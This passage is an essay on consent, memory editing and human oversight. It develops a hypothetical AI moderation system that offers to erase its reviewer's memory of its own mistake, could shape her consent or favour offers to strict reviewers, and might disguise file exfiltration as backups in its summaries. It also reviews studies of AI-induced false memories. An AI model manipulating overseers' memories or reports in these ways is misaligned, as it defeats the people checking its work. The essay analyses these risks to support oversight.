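### What a squeeze proves

A patient who squeezes on command has very probably heard, understood and acted on the words. Lennertz and colleagues checked this by also reading patients a nonsense statement. Thirteen people moved after the command but not after the nonsense, and four did the reverse. This suggests that the responses weren't all random twitches, though the difference only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.049).

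She may not have felt the surgery or been frightened. Pandit has argued that some patients who respond are in a state he calls *dysanaesthesia*, in which they can hear a voice but are cut off from what the surgeon is doing to them. His evidence is that they squeeze when asked but don't use the free hand to attract attention during the operation, as a person in agony presumably would. His explanation might be right for some of them. It fits less well with the patients who signalled pain, but they were answering a question just after intubation, before the surgeon started cutting.

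The absence of a squeeze proves even less, because the patient may be awake but too confused to follow the instruction, or the cuff may have stopped her hand from working. Brain monitors don't reliably show whether she is awake either. Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017), in *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia*, call the forearm test the gold standard and conclude that patients can respond deliberately even while showing a brain-wave pattern associated with anaesthesia. Pandit and Nimmo add that a low score on a common monitor makes later recall unlikely, but not necessarily wakefulness.

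### Why asking afterwards fails

Robert Sanders, the senior author of the 2022 study, told the University of Sydney that it was "very important to note" that patients did not remember responding. People who do not remember waking are presumably less likely to relive it as trauma. But we cannot tell from their lack of memory how much those patients suffered at the time, and pain still hurts even if it is later forgotten. Forgetting may not prevent all later harm either. *General Anesthesia*, a review of what anaesthesia reveals about consciousness, notes that patients may keep implicit memories, which can affect them even if they cannot recall the event. Pandit and Nimmo say that nobody has followed a large group of responders for long enough to find out whether they suffer psychological effects.

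If a hospital judged its anaesthetists only by asking patients afterwards whether they had been awake, an anaesthetist could get excellent results by giving less anaesthetic and a more effective amnesic drug, even though more patients would wake during their procedures. Longer and more careful interviews would identify some patients who remembered being awake but hadn't said so, though not those who had never formed the memory.

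The same is true of the night reviewer. If the company asks her every morning whether the AI system did anything alarming, she will honestly answer "no" both after a quiet night and after a night she can't remember. Her sincerity and confidence don't help the company tell the two apart, so it needs an independent record made during the night.

The forearm test provides something close to this, because another person observes the squeeze when it happens and can write it down. But if only the anaesthetist who chose the dose writes it down, the record depends on the person whose work it is supposed to check. A researcher or a second clinician would be a better witness. In practice there is usually no such record. A survey for the audit found that only 14 of more than 8,500 senior anaesthetists in Britain ever used the technique. Pandit and Nimmo suggest that the rest may be unfamiliar with it,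 worry that it would distract them from other parts of the patient's care, or doubt that it is worth doing.

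## An AI that asks its overseer's permission to edit a memory

An AI system that offers to remove a memory from its overseer often has something to gain from the forgetting, and people rely on the overseer to check the system's work. This differs from an anaesthetist giving a patient a drug that stops her remembering, because he usually gains nothing from her forgetting and nobody relies on her to check his work.

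Suppose an AI system sorts the videos that people upload to a large website, and a reviewer checks a sample of its decisions. One night the sample includes a film of a real murder, which the system had passed as harmless. She marks the decision as wrong in the system's log. Three weeks later she still sees the film whenever she closes her eyes, and she is barely sleeping. The system offers to remove the memory. Suppose also that it can do so safely and precisely.

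### The case for saying yes

The offer could be a good one. Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu point out in *Should We Be Erasing Memories?* that in post-traumatic stress disorder, painful memories intrude on a person's thoughts and damage her ability to live an ordinary life. In the best case for the system, the reviewer raises the subject herself, and the system tells her exactly what it would remove, how often such edits have gone wrong, and what else might help, including therapy and waiting. She thinks about it for a week and still wants the edit. Her consent would then satisfy Beauchamp and Faden's seven elements better than the consent many hospital patients give.

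Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, propose that people should be free to decide whether to modify their own memories, as long as they don't harm others, or harm themselves in certain ways, and have no apparent duty to keep the memory. Nash, Berkowitz and Roche (2016), in *Public Attitudes on the Ethics of Deceptively Planting False Memories*, cite a study in which 54 percent of people said they would want the option of a memory-dampening drug after a violent crime, though only 18 percent said they would take it.

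Losing the memory of one film also seems a small loss. Robillard and Illes (2016), in *Manipulating Memories*, compare selective erasure with dementia. A person with Alzheimer's disease can't control which memories go or how fast, whereas the reviewer would choose one memory to lose and would lose no others. They also cite a study of 248 patients with degenerative brain diseases in which changes in moral behaviour, not memory loss, most altered the patients' perceived identity. This is reassuring as long as the edit doesn't change the reviewer's moral behaviour.

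The reviewer would need to know which part of the memory the system meant to remove. Leuenberger distinguishes the facts a memory contains, the images and feelings that come with it, and the sense that the event happened to oneself. A person can lose one of these and keep another. After an accident, a man known as R.B. could still picture himself studying with friends in his college residence, but the scene no longer felt like his own. So the system might remove only the pictures, leaving the reviewer with the knowledge that the system had passed a film of a murder, or it might remove the whole episode. Her sleep might improve about as much either way, but the difference greatly affects whether she can withdraw her consent, approve of the edit later, or go on doing her job.

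### Agreeing beforehand

The system that explains the edit to the overseer also stands to gain from it. If she forgets the episode, nobody will remember seeing the system's mistake, and the only record of it will be in the system's own log. The system could influence her without lying, because it chooses which facts come first, how realistic the alternatives sound, and whether to discuss the matter at four in the morning or after lunch. We let surgeons explain operations they stand to gain from, but a patient can ask another surgeon and isn't responsible for catching the first one's mistakes.

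Consent to an edit can also be hard to withdraw. The edit may take only a moment, and once it is done the reviewer can no longer stop it. She might still want the memory back, perhaps because the police have asked about the film. But she can't ask for it if she has also forgotten the edit, and she might not feel that anything is missing. Robillard and Illes cite research in which people with dementia who were less aware of their memory loss had a more positive and sharper sense of who they were. Dementia is a poor model for a single edit, but the research suggests that a person's certainty about who they are is weak evidence that their memory is intact.

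The philosopher L. A. Paul raised a more general doubt in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learnt without having them, and also change what she cares about most. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. A woman deciding whether to have one can't know what it will be like for her, and she can't simply consult her present values, because the experience may replace them. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* quotes a related worry from John Stuart Mill, who makes an exception to the rule that people judge their own interests best for someone who decides irrevocably, before she has the relevant experience, what will be good for her at some distant time.

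In one respect the reviewer is better placed than a prospective parent, because she hadn't seen the film a month ago and so knows quite well what life without it is like. But the edit wouldn't return her to that life. Leuenberger points out that traits can survive the loss of the memories that helped form them. If the murder took place in a car park, she might still feel sick in car parks without knowing why.

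Other changes might disappear along with the memory. If she has been stricter about borderline videos since that night, and thinks she used to be too lax, the edit might make her lax again. Experiments on food suggest that what people remember can affect what they want. Nash and colleagues describe studies in which adults came to believe, falsely, that spoiled peach yogurt had made them ill as children, and then ate less peach yogurt in a taste test a week later. Removing a memory could presumably change a preference too, though a food preference is very different from a reviewer's professional standards.

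Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people can choose rationally even when they expect their values to change. Roughly, a person should score her options by a weighted average of the values she has held, holds now and will hold later. This seems sensible for someone wondering whether to have children or change career. It helps the reviewer less, because the edit may determine which later values go into the average. An edit that makes her more easy-going will score well partly for that reason. She could give no weight to values that the edit produces, but then she would be judging it by the values she has now.

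People sometimes have good reason to bind their later selves. Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later commands, because he knows the Sirens' song will make him want to go to them. Dworkin thinks the crew may ignore him even if he claims to have changed his mind, since that is the change he wanted to guard against. Psychiatrists have borrowed the idea for the *Ulysses contract*, in which a patient with an illness such as bipolar disorder asks her doctors, while she is well, to treat her during a later episode even if she refuses.

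The comparison doesn't favour the edit. The Sirens' song ends, and Odysseus gets his judgement back. His sailors have wax in their ears, so the song can't affect the people holding him to his decision. The reviewer would have to rely on the system both to carry out the edit and to keep it in place, and the effect would never wear off. There is also less reason to overrule her afterwards, because she would be perfectly competent and merely less well informed. (Even the Dutch patient with the brain stimulator, who did lose his competence, could regain it whenever somebody stopped the current.)

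Philosophers disagree about whether an earlier decision should prevail when the person can no longer reconsider it. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives* discusses Margo, a woman with dementia who had made an advance directive. Ronald Dworkin argued that doctors should respect it because interests such as autonomy generally matter more than a person's enjoyment of her experiences, but Rebecca Dresser disagreed. The reviewer's case is easier than Margo's. If the reviewer wants the memory back and the system can restore it, she should have it, regardless of what she signed.

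A Ulysses contract would be more useful for refusing edits. On her first day, the reviewer could tell her employer to refuse any edit she requests during a shift or within a month of seeing something terrible. That would protect her from a decision made in distress, and a person could enforce it without involving the system.

### Approving afterwards

If the reviewer's advance consent is doubtful, perhaps her later approval could make up for it. *Ratification* is approval that a person gives after an intervention has changed her. Gerald Dworkin suggests something like this for children. He describes a parent's restrictions as a wager that the child will eventually see their wisdom, and calls that later approval "future-oriented consent". For adults, he instead asks whether fully rational people would agree to a restriction as a kind of insurance against their own weakness and ignorance.

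Carter (1976), in *Justifying Paternalism*, gave later consent a much larger role. She argued that consent given before or after an interference can justify interfering with someone for their own good. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) quotes her conditions, under which it is even enough that the person is disposed to consent when asked or given a relevant piece of information.

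If any later consent counted, people could justify almost anything by changing the victim's mind. If a hypnotist steals a man's car and then makes him glad to be rid of it, he has still stolen the car. Carter also considered brainwashing, which led her to restrict the kind of later consent that counts. Someone's approval can't justify an intervention if the intervention caused it.

Approval can still count in favour of an intervention that caused it. Patients approve of a painkiller because it stops their pain, and there is nothing suspicious about that. Similarly, the reviewer might approve of the edit because she can sleep again. But she might also approve because she has forgotten her reasons to object, such as the film being evidence of the system's mistake. Only the approval that comes from sleeping better counts in favour of the edit.

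Education also leads people to approve of it later. *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) discusses Haley Richmond's observation that successful parents restrict their children in ways the children later appreciate, because the parents have also taught them the values by which they judge the restrictions. If that is legitimate, why is an edit any different?

Chwang suggests that when brainwashing changes someone's opinion, her earlier opinion should count for more. But this doesn't separate education from indoctrination, since a small child has no earlier opinion about either. He therefore looks at what caused the person's approval. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reasoning, whereas a pedestrian dragged off an unsafe bridge can still reason about whether he minds. Chwang leaves open exactly which causes of approval are acceptable.

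Theories of autonomy offer two ways to fill this in. On a *historical* account, whether a value is a person's own depends on how she acquired it. On a *counterfactual* account, it depends on what she would think under better conditions, such as knowing everything relevant. John Christman's theory uses both. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she either didn't resist the process that gave it to her or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention to it, and if nothing prevented her from reflecting on it properly.

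Good education usually passes these tests. A woman whose parents taught her to value obedience can remember the lessons, read writers who disagree, and decide that her parents were wrong. Some real upbringings would fail, including those that punish children for asking questions, but that seems right.

The reviewer's edit does fairly well on the historical test, because she thought about it and asked for it. The counterfactual test is harder to apply, because finding out whether she would still approve requires telling her what she lost. This is easy if the system removed only the pictures, since she still knows that the film existed and that the system had passed it. If it removed everything, anyone asking for her approval must either withhold the most important fact or tell her again. Telling her might be less cruel than it sounds, because a description of a murder is much less vivid than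 a film of one. She could probably learn what happened and keep most of the relief.

Chwang also distinguishes later consent from gratitude. If a prankster throws someone's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it, the owner can be glad of the result and still demand payment for the bag. For Chwang, consenting afterwards means not minding, in the sense of giving up the complaint, which is different from having no attitude at all. So a reviewer who doesn't know about an edit hasn't consented to it by not complaining.

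Another objection is that the rightness of an action would depend on luck. Chwang quotes Van De Veer's point that lightning might kill the person before she gives the expected consent. Chwang replies that acting on earlier consent can also go wrong by chance, for example if someone has misled the surgeon about what the patient agreed to. That is a fair answer for a surgeon or a parent, but a system that can change people's preferences can bring about the approval it predicts, so that approval depends less on luck.

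Later approval may not justify an intervention. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* considers a person who is stopped from crossing an unsafe bridge and condemns whoever stopped him. His complaint makes it wrong to stop him again, but the original interference was still justified if nobody knew at the time that he would object. The same seems true of approval. If the reviewer knows what happened and is content, she can let the edit stand and drop her complaint, but this doesn't show that the system was entitled to make the edit.

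Nash and colleagues asked people to imagine learning afterwards that their memories had been edited, using an invented treatment for obesity. They recruited 922 British and American adults and excluded 164 who failed an attention check, leaving 758. Participants imagined that they were morbidly obese, that therapy had improved their diet, and that months later the therapist admitted planting false childhood memories. Some read about happy memories of trying healthy foods such as asparagus, and others about memories of being sick after eating foods such as ice cream. Half also read statistics about the costs of obesity.

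On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant strongly agreeing that the therapy would be acceptable, people gave an average of 3.93 for using it on themselves and 3.78 for using it on other obese people. Although these averages are near the midpoint, the most common answer was complete rejection, and a sizeable minority accepted the therapy completely. People were slightly more favourable when the memories were happy, while the statistics made no reliable difference. How much people generally liked to be in control of their lives did not matter either, although the researchers had expected it to.

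In a second study, 240 people explained their views in their own words. Thirty-seven percent worried about the consequences. Thirty-six percent thought the benefits could justify the method, and 32 percent thought they couldn't. Only 10 percent gave the lack of consent as a reason against the therapy, though 23 percent said getting consent could make it more acceptable. One person complained that informing the patient afterwards was "putting the cart before the horse". When Nash and colleagues asked about never telling the patient, 23 percent thought this would be worse and 7 percent thought it would be better.

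This is limited evidence about the reviewer, whose system would remove a memory openly rather than plant one by deception. It also shows only how people imagine they would feel, since no therapist had altered anyone's memory. That is an advantage here, because the therapy can't have produced any of their approval.

### Would she be true to herself?

Some objections to memory editing would apply even if the reviewer's consent were perfect. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, warned that selectively altering memories could distort people's identities. It said that people might pursue happiness by "willingly abandoning or compromising our own truthful identities" (quoted in Tan and Lim).

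Alexandre Erler made this worry more concrete in *Does memory modification threaten our authenticity?* (2011), and Lavazza's *Memory-Modulation* (2018) retells one of his examples. Years later, the classmates who bullied Elisabeth and Sonya at school invite them to parties. Sonya goes happily, but Elisabeth wants an apology first. Elisabeth then takes propranolol, her resentment fades, and she mixes with her old classmates as if she had forgiven them, though nobody has apologised. Erler thinks she is no longer being true to herself, because her real convictions demanded an apology. Lavazza adds that her commitment to fighting bullying might weaken too. He also notes the objection that forgiving involves thinking about the wrong and coming to terms with it, so a drug that only dulls a memory may not have made her forgive anyone.

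The reviewer's strictness since the murder may be part of her true self in the same way, but it is hard to know. The film may have shown her what she had always believed, or it may have frightened her into a severity she would reject after a few good nights' sleep. *Erasing traumatic memories* raises the more basic problem that the idea of authenticity seems to assume a firm core to the person, an assumption that cognitive science is putting in doubt. Erler himself later argued for a "radically pluralistic" view of authenticity in *Optogenetic Memory Modification and the Many Facets of Authenticity* (2021).

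Leuenberger's *narrative account* starts from the story a person tells herself about her life, and it doesn't need a fixed core. She is authentic if she lives by a story that gives a reasonably clear picture of who she is and doesn't distort or ignore much of what happened. Forgetting something trivial does little harm to such a story, but losing a memory that explains why she acts as she does is more serious. In Leuenberger's version of the bullying case, the woman still cares about her anti-bullying campaign after erasing the memories, but she has lost one of her reasons for caring.

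Leuenberger also notes that a person who deletes her own view of an event can no longer contradict what others say about it, which makes her easier to manipulate. If the reviewer loses the whole episode, the system's log may contain the only remaining account of it. Zawadzki (2023) warns more generally in *The Ethics of Memory Modification* that editing memories without regard to a person's social life may leave her unable to construct her identity autonomously. A reviewer who can't follow her colleagues' conversation about the worst night of her career would face this problem on a small scale.

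These are good reasons for her to keep the facts and lose only the pictures, which Leuenberger thinks would probably leave authenticity intact. They don't seem strong enough for anyone else to forbid the edit. People simplify and forget much of their lives anyway, and three weeks of poor sleep also make it hard to be the person one wants to be.

### A duty to remember

Liao and Sandberg hold that people may edit their own memories only if they have no duty to keep them. Nash and colleagues cite one possible reason for such a duty, Tenenbaum and Reese's argument that memories of terrible experiences help create safeguards for other people. Nash and colleagues also report that legal scholars have debated whether crime victims have a moral duty to remember, since dulling their memories might damage evidence. The President's Council asked whether Holocaust survivors had a duty to bear witness,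 even if forgetting would be better for them.

It seems harsh to impose this duty on victims, who didn't choose to become witnesses and would have to go on suffering for other people's benefit. An overseer is in a different position because part of the job she accepted is to notice and remember what a system does. The website's users, the company and possibly the dead man's family depend on her to do it.

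The overseer's consent can waive only her own claims. If the system wrongs her by editing her memory, she can forgive it, and if she permits the edit beforehand, it may not wrong her at all. But she holds her power to check the system on behalf of other people, so she can't give it away, even by sincere consent, just as a trustee can't give away the trust's money.

So a rule against such edits needn't be paternalistic. Dworkin defines paternalism as interference justified purely by the good of the person coerced. An employer who stops an overseer from accepting an edit can do so for the sake of everyone who relies on her. Even Mill, who rejected almost all paternalism, accepted restricting a person's freedom to prevent harm to others.

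It would still be cruel to make her keep remembering a murder for the company's sake. Other people need somebody to know that the system passed the film, to find out why, and to keep checking the system by a standard it hasn't influenced, but they don't need her to have nightmares. If she reports the mistake to a person who can act on it, most of her duty to remember is over. Some of what she learnt won't fit into a report, such as a sense of which harmless-looking videos are about to turn violent. Losing that matters, but companies accept the same loss whenever an experienced reviewer resigns.

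Trauma may also make a reviewer worse at her job. If she now looks away whenever a video shows a car park, editing the memory might improve her work, but she and the system shouldn't settle that question between themselves. Someone responsible for the people who rely on her should decide whether she can go on checking the system after the edit.

### What safeguards could do

The system isn't neutral, so an independent adviser would help. Dworkin imagines something similar for people considering suicide, a board made up of a psychologist and another member whom the applicant chooses. The board would have to meet the applicant and talk to him, but he wouldn't need its approval. That seems about right for the reviewer's own consent. She should have to hear from someone with nothing to gain, and then decide for herself. But she should need her employer's approval to continue working as an overseer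 after an edit. The adviser also needs sources of information about the risks other than the system, because otherwise he can only repeat its explanation.

Dworkin also suggests a waiting period for irreversible decisions that people make while frightened or depressed. But Lavazza reports that propranolol works better the sooner accident victims take it after the accident, and if memory editing had the same limitation, a month's delay could make it too late for the edit to work. A shorter wait, or an edit that removes less, might be a reasonable compromise.

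Before any edit, the reviewer should describe in her own words what she saw and what the system did, and give the account to someone who can keep it beyond the system's reach. Her supervisor should get a plain report of the system's mistake immediately, because a record that nobody reads can't be used to correct anything. The more painful description should stay sealed until she or an investigator needs it, so that she doesn't read it by accident. She should also keep the memory of having agreed to the edit, or at least have a person remind her of it regularly, so that she knows the sealed description exists.

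Reversibility would make her decision less risky, though it may be hard to combine with precision. Robillard and Illes observe that some existing ways of altering the brain are precise but irreversible, while others are reversible but less precise. Even a perfect reversal would restore only the memory. If she had spent two months approving videos she would otherwise have rejected, those videos would still be on the website. And if only the system could reverse the edit, she would depend on it to restore a memory that is evidence of its mistake.

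The cleanest solution is for the overseer to leave her role first. She reports what she knows, hands the work to someone else, and then has the edit as a private person. Her employer should offer her another job at the same pay. Otherwise she might keep the memory, and keep losing sleep over it, because she needs the income.

Leaving creates its own risk if the system decides who gets an offer. The system could offer relief mainly to its strictest reviewers and, as they left, end up with more lenient overseers without editing the memory of anyone who stayed. The employer could watch for this by recording who receives offers and who leaves, but prohibiting the system from offering edits to its own overseers would be simpler. If the technique is good for the reviewer, a doctor with no connection to the system can offer it to her.

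## AI summaries and interviews that change what witnesses remember

Reading a description of an event can change a witness's memory of it without her consent, and she may never notice. Psychologists have studied this effect for about fifty years, first with questions and texts written by people, and more recently with chatbots, AI-written summaries and AI-edited pictures.

### The misinformation effect

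People who see an event and then receive misleading information about it often misremember it. Psychologists call this the *misinformation effect*, and Elizabeth Loftus did much of the work that established it. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes her early study with John Palmer, in which people watched a video of a car accident and estimated how fast the cars were going. Their estimates differed markedly depending on the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "bumped".

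In a 1978 experiment, Loftus, Miller and Burns showed people slides of a car at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. They then asked a question that mentioned the wrong sign in passing. Many people later picked the wrong sign as the one they had seen.

Loftus thought the new information could replace the old memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza objected in *Misleading Postevent Information and Memory for Events* (1985) that people could give the same wrong answers even if their memories were intact. Someone who never noticed the sign has no reason to doubt a text that mentions one, so she repeats what it says. Someone else may remember the sign correctly but trust the text more than her own memory.

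To test whether false information erases the original memory, McCloskey and Zaragoza showed people slides of a theft that included a hammer, and later told some of them it was a screwdriver. They then asked everyone to choose between a hammer and a wrench. If the false information had erased the memory of the hammer, the people who received it should have done worse, but they did about as well as the others.

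But misled people aren't always just deferring to the text. In *Misleading Suggestions Can Impair Eyewitnesses' Ability to Remember Event Details*, Lindsay (1990) warned participants before the test that the text they had read contained no correct answers. Participants mostly kept the text's details out of their answers when it was easy to tell the text apart from the event, but when it was hard, they still reported some of those details as things they had seen. So the misinformation effect probably has several causes, and overwriting may be one of the smaller ones.

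The cause matters to the night reviewer's employer mainly because it determines what can be corrected. A better question might bring out her original memory if it survives, but if she never formed one or has lost it, only a record can supply the answer.

### One changed road sign

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) repeated the road-sign experiment with a summary written by ChatGPT. They made two 25-second animations in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. In both, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up as the driver walks over. The junction has a stop sign in one animation and a yield sign in the other.

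A Czech news article, Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, describes the procedure. Participants watched a video and read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later, because delayed information has more influence on the original memory. They saw one sentence per page and had to wait at least a second before moving to the next, so they couldn't skim. The researchers then asked them about the sign and told them to answer only from their memory of the video.

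The analysis covered 328 people. According to Techno-Science, 83.6 percent of those who had read an accurate summary named the right sign, compared with 44.8 percent of those who had read a misleading one. The researchers, not ChatGPT, deliberately introduced the error about the sign, so the result shows how a false detail can affect a reader but doesn't measure how often ChatGPT gets road signs wrong.

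The two figures also show roughly how many people the summary swayed. If the groups were otherwise alike and the summary never pushed anyone away from the sign it mentioned, about 45 in every 100 people would have named the right sign whichever version they read, and about 16 would have been wrong either way. The remaining 39 or so would have named whichever sign the summary mentioned.

That is a large effect, but some of those 39 people in 100 may never have noticed the sign, so they didn't necessarily lose a memory of it. Half the participants read an accurate summary and half a misleading one, so the study didn't measure how many people would have remembered the sign without reading either. *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*, an article on the Italian site TecnoAndroid, claims that more than half the participants had a false memory implanted. That counts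 every wrong answer as a false memory, including those that people would have given anyway.

### Errors that nobody planted

Sim and colleagues separately examined unaltered chatbot summaries of these videos. They asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to summarise each video five times, for a total of twenty summaries. They used a neutral prompt and asked for everything essential in at least 300 words.

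All twenty summaries contained errors. TecnoAndroid reports that they averaged about 305 words and had between 7 and 21 errors each. The researchers had listed 19 central details, and the summaries left out an average of 51.6 percent of them. Nineteen of the twenty didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and some stated that there was no pedestrian.

The two chatbots left out almost the same amount but made different mistakes. Centrum.cz reports critical inaccuracies in all of Gemini's summaries and 30 percent of ChatGPT's. Gemini tended to confuse the direction of the turn or the order of events. Seventy percent of ChatGPT's summaries and half of Gemini's contained invented details, such as reckless manoeuvres and extra vehicles. Yael Eiger told The National, in *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026), that she was "struck by how bad the summaries were".

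Twenty summaries of two short animations are a poor guide to AI summaries in general. Chatbots seem to do much better with text. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles and found that the article supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted only 2.5 percent. Summaries in a smaller sample from the same study averaged about ten sentences, which would mean roughly one contradicted sentence in every four summaries. The method also doesn't check for omissions, so a summary that left out the most important fact in the article could still get a perfect score.

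The accident summaries' main problem was omission, but the memory experiment tested a substitution. Nobody has shown that reading a summary that leaves out a collision makes people forget one they watched. They might just think the summary was bad. But someone who hadn't seen the video would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Some American police forces already use AI to turn body-camera recordings into written reports, usually with a person assigned to check them. TecnoAndroid mentions a report in which an officer turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Any reader would catch that mistake, but if a report falsely says that a driver ran a stop sign, an officer reading it two days after attending the accident might miss the error and then remember seeing it happen.

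### An interviewer that agrees with the witness

A conversation can mislead someone more than a list of questions can. Chan and colleagues at MIT, working with Loftus, showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery. Three of the study's four groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false information. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

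The first of these groups answered the questions in an online survey. The second got them from a scripted chatbot. The third talked to a language-model chatbot that commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to agree with whatever the person said. If someone said there was a camera, it praised her attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces. The control group answered no misleading questions before the memory test.

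Everyone then took a memory test, and took it again a week later. The percentages below are the average share of the five false details that people remembered as true. (The paper sometimes describes 36.4 percent as a share of users, but it comes from an average of 1.82 false memories out of a possible five.)

| Group | Straight away | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
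| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so the chat format alone apparently made little difference. The effect came from agreeing and elaborating. That finding applies to a chatbot instructed to agree, and one that corrected people's mistakes might have the opposite effect.

The gap also narrowed over the week. At first, the people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot had more than three times as many false memories as the control group, but a week later they had less than twice as many. This was because the control group's false memories had nearly doubled, not because the chatbot group's had decreased. The control group's increase was perhaps because their memories had faded or because the first test had mentioned the same false details. Headlines about AI tripling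 false memories therefore fit the results from the first few minutes better than those from a week later.

After talking to this chatbot, people were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group was, and they were still more confident a week later. But on average, they were less than half as confident in their false memories as in their true ones. An investigator might learn something by asking a witness "How sure are you?", but not enough to tell which of that witness's details were wrong.

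These participants hadn't consented to having their memories altered the way a patient consents to midazolam. The researchers told them the study was about how people respond to video of a crime, because knowing the real purpose would have put them on their guard. Research ethics often permits this kind of deception when the likely harm is small and participants learn the truth afterwards. A witness in a real police interview would have a much stronger complaint, since the false memory could help convict somebody.

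People can also come to remember whole events that never happened. Chan and colleagues describe Loftus's "Lost in the Mall" study, in which 25 percent of people falsely remembered getting lost in a shopping mall as children. A larger replication found 35 percent. An analysis that pooled eight such studies, with 423 participants, found a rate of 30.4 percent, with another 23 percent accepting the event to some degree. These studies generally took more effort than showing people one summary, but they make it hard to argue that important memories are safe because only minor details can change.

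### Edited pictures and misleading chats

The MIT group also tested pictures, showing 200 people 24 ordinary photographs of subjects such as weddings and city streets, according to *研究发现：AI 可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. After a short break, some people saw the originals again while others saw versions that AI had altered, for example by changing a facial expression or adding soldiers. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) compared four groups of 50. People who saw AI-generated videos made from edited photographs had 2.05 times as many false recollections as the control group, and 1.19 times as much confidence in them.

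IT之家 also reports that deepfake videos don't reliably create more false memories than text does. In another experiment it describes, nearly half the participants claimed to remember film remakes that don't exist, including a version of *The Matrix* with Will Smith. The MIT result may have depended on people seeing an altered copy of the picture they were later asked about.

*Slip Through the Chat* describes another experiment by the group, in which 180 people read three articles, on a British shoplifting case, the funding of drug development, and Thai politics after the 2023 election. Some then read AI summaries, and others discussed the articles with a chatbot. In each format, the researchers gave some people false information and others none. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that the misleading chats increased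 false memories and reduced people's memory of correct information. The MIT Media Lab reports that these chats produced significantly more false recollections than misleading text did.

The loss of correct information is the more worrying result for oversight. An overseer who has picked up one false detail may still remember enough to notice that the story is inconsistent, but if she has also lost some of the true details, she has less to check it against. The study was small, with 180 people spread over several groups, and its chatbot had instructions to mislead.

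### Forgetting where a memory came from

People can misattribute ideas as well as events. IT之家 describes an experiment in which people developed ideas with and without AI help. A week later, they struggled to tell which ideas were their own and which were the AI's. They were most confused about mixed work, where either the idea or the text that developed it had come from AI.

If the system suggests that copied files are usually backups, and the reviewer develops the idea in her own notes, she may later remember it as her own conclusion. She will then defend it as her own, and a manager who asks her for a second opinion on the system's claim will hear the same claim repeated.

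Readers also misjudge how much a summary has influenced them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people about four products on Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Participants first saw the product description, then either an AI summary of customers' reviews or some of the reviews themselves, and finally whichever they had not yet seen. The summaries had positive and negative versions, and participants gave their opinions at every stage.

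Both sources changed people's opinions. Participants consistently rated the customers' own reviews as more helpful, even when the AI summary had influenced them more. The study was about shopping opinions, so it doesn't show that people underrate a summary's effect on their memories. It still gives an employer a reason to be careful when a reviewer says that she glanced at the system's account but made up her own mind, because she may be honestly mistaken about what swayed her.

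### Do warnings help?

Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a professional human transcriber had, though the text came from ChatGPT in both cases. Among those who read the misleading version, 46.3 percent of the people who thought an AI had written it named the right sign, compared with 43.4 percent of those who thought a person had. The difference wasn't statistically significant. People's trust in AI and their experience with chatbots also made no detectable difference.

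Only about 160 people read the misleading version, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the label. But labeling the text "written by AI" does not solve the problem, since more than half the people who saw that label still got the sign wrong. MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* reports a similar result from the group's own experiments, in which people formed false memories even when they knew the text and images were AI-generated.

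Evidence from a related problem suggests that a more specific warning might not work much better. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three banners on 2,610 people who asked for advice from a *sycophantic* chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on what people thought of it. The other two banners, one describing the sycophancy and one also describing its likely impact, made people think the chatbot was less objective and its answers were worse, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

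Labels can also make people trust accurate text less. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) found that readers who saw a plain "Made with AI" label discounted true and false information alike. It proposes showing readers how much evidence supports a text, which helped people tell truth from fabrication in its user test. But a technical check found that a popular misconception can also seem to have plenty of evidence behind it.

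One possible reason a label lowers people's trust in a text without protecting their memory is that they later recall the detail without recalling the warning. That fits Lindsay's finding that people kept false details out of their answers when they could easily distinguish the text from the event. This explanation also suggests that a general warning such as "this summary may contain errors" is much less useful than a specific one such as "the summary gives the wrong sign", which a system can't display unless somebody has already found the mistake.

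### Would it help to see the record first?

Suppose the night reviewer's log shows the system copying files to an outside server. By morning, the system has written a summary that lists the destination as a backup server. If the reviewer reads only the summary, she will probably believe it. If she reads the summary and then the log, she may notice the discrepancy, or she may miss it because she skims the log expecting to find a backup.

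The shopping study gives some support for reading the log first. Whatever people saw first anchored their judgement, and the AI summaries influenced them more when shown before the customers' reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and people generally sided with them when they conflicted with the summaries. By analogy, the summary should sway a reviewer less if they have already read the log.

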